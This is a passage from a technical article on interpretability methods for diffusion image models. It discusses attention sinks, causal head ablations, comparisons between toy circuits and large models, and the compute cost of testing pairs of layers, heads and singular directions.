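The choice of score can also reverse a conclusion. When Wu and Summa blocked 10 sinks, HPS-v2 fell by 0.005 more than under random blocking, and when they blocked 50, it fell by 0.020 more, while CLIP similarity showed no clear change. The sinks would therefore seem dispensable judging by CLIP similarity alone, but not by HPS-v2.

Attention can also be a poor guide to which heads, layers and steps cause an effect. In Jeong and Lee's prompts, the dominant word received the most attention in layers 8 to 10 at the first step, in 84 percent of cases in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 54 percent in 2.1. Yet the single-head interventions that removed the dominance were concentrated in layers 1 to 6.

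Giving each head a separate score for each combination of denoising stage, prompt type and outcome helps with these problems. With three stages, two prompt sets and four outcomes, each head has 24 scores instead of one, which creates more chances for a false positive. In a cross-attention transformer, the singular directions of a head's value-output matrix don't need separate analysis for each denoising step, because the matrix is the same at every step.

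### From two shapes to a thousand heads

The clearest circuits come from small models. Wang and colleagues found theirs in a model with 144 cross-attention heads that draws two coloured shapes. FLUX.1-dev has 1,368 heads and Qwen-Image has 1,440, and both can draw a much wider range of images. Training a model on one task creates no pressure for a head to handle both relations and, say, painters' styles.

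Changing the text encoder alone changed the circuit, even within the toy task. In the pretrained PixArt-Σ, which also uses T5, blocking tokens suggested that both the relation word and the object words carry spatial information, whereas the small T5 model hardly needed the relation word. So the pretrained model doesn't simply contain a larger copy of the toy circuit.

Head numbers don't correspond between training runs either. *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (2026) tracked the heads that link video frames as the models trained. Heads whose concentration rose sharply kept appearing in the first block with such heads, but their numbers within that block matched between runs only as often as chance would predict. The mathematics leads us to expect this, because swapping two heads' slices in all four weight matrices leaves the layer's output unchanged,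 so only the random initialisation favours one head number over another.

A layer is a better unit than a numbered head for comparing models, at least models of the same design. To compare heads, an analyst has to match them by what they attend to and what they write. A toy circuit is most useful for making specific predictions about a large model, such as a ramp-shaped attention map for "above". Showing that the large model relies on that mechanism requires ablations in the large model itself, with random heads as a control.

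### What each unit costs

Because of compensation, units must be tested together, and the number of combinations depends heavily on whether the unit is a layer, a head or a singular direction. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has 16 cross-attention layers and 195 heads with 64 singular directions each. The table gives the number of images needed to test the removal of every pair once on each of GenEval's 553 prompts.

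| Unit | Number | Pairs | Images needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 16 | 120 | 66,360 |
| Head | 195 | 18,915 | about 10.5 million |
| Singular direction | 12,480 | about 77.9 million | about 43 billion |

Testing every pair of layers is practical, but testing every pair of heads takes a lot of compute, and testing every pair of directions is infeasible. Researchers therefore have to rank pairs of heads or directions first to choose which to test. That ranking usually comes from attention weights or the weight matrices, so it has the weaknesses described above.

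A compromise is to test pairs of layers first, then test pairs of heads only from the layers that matter. If four layers matter, they contain about 49 heads on average, and testing all 1,176 pairs of those heads takes about 650,000 images. Starting with pairs of layers is important because a search that tested layers one at a time would have discarded layer 2 in Li and Wang's model, where removing that layer alone had almost no effect.
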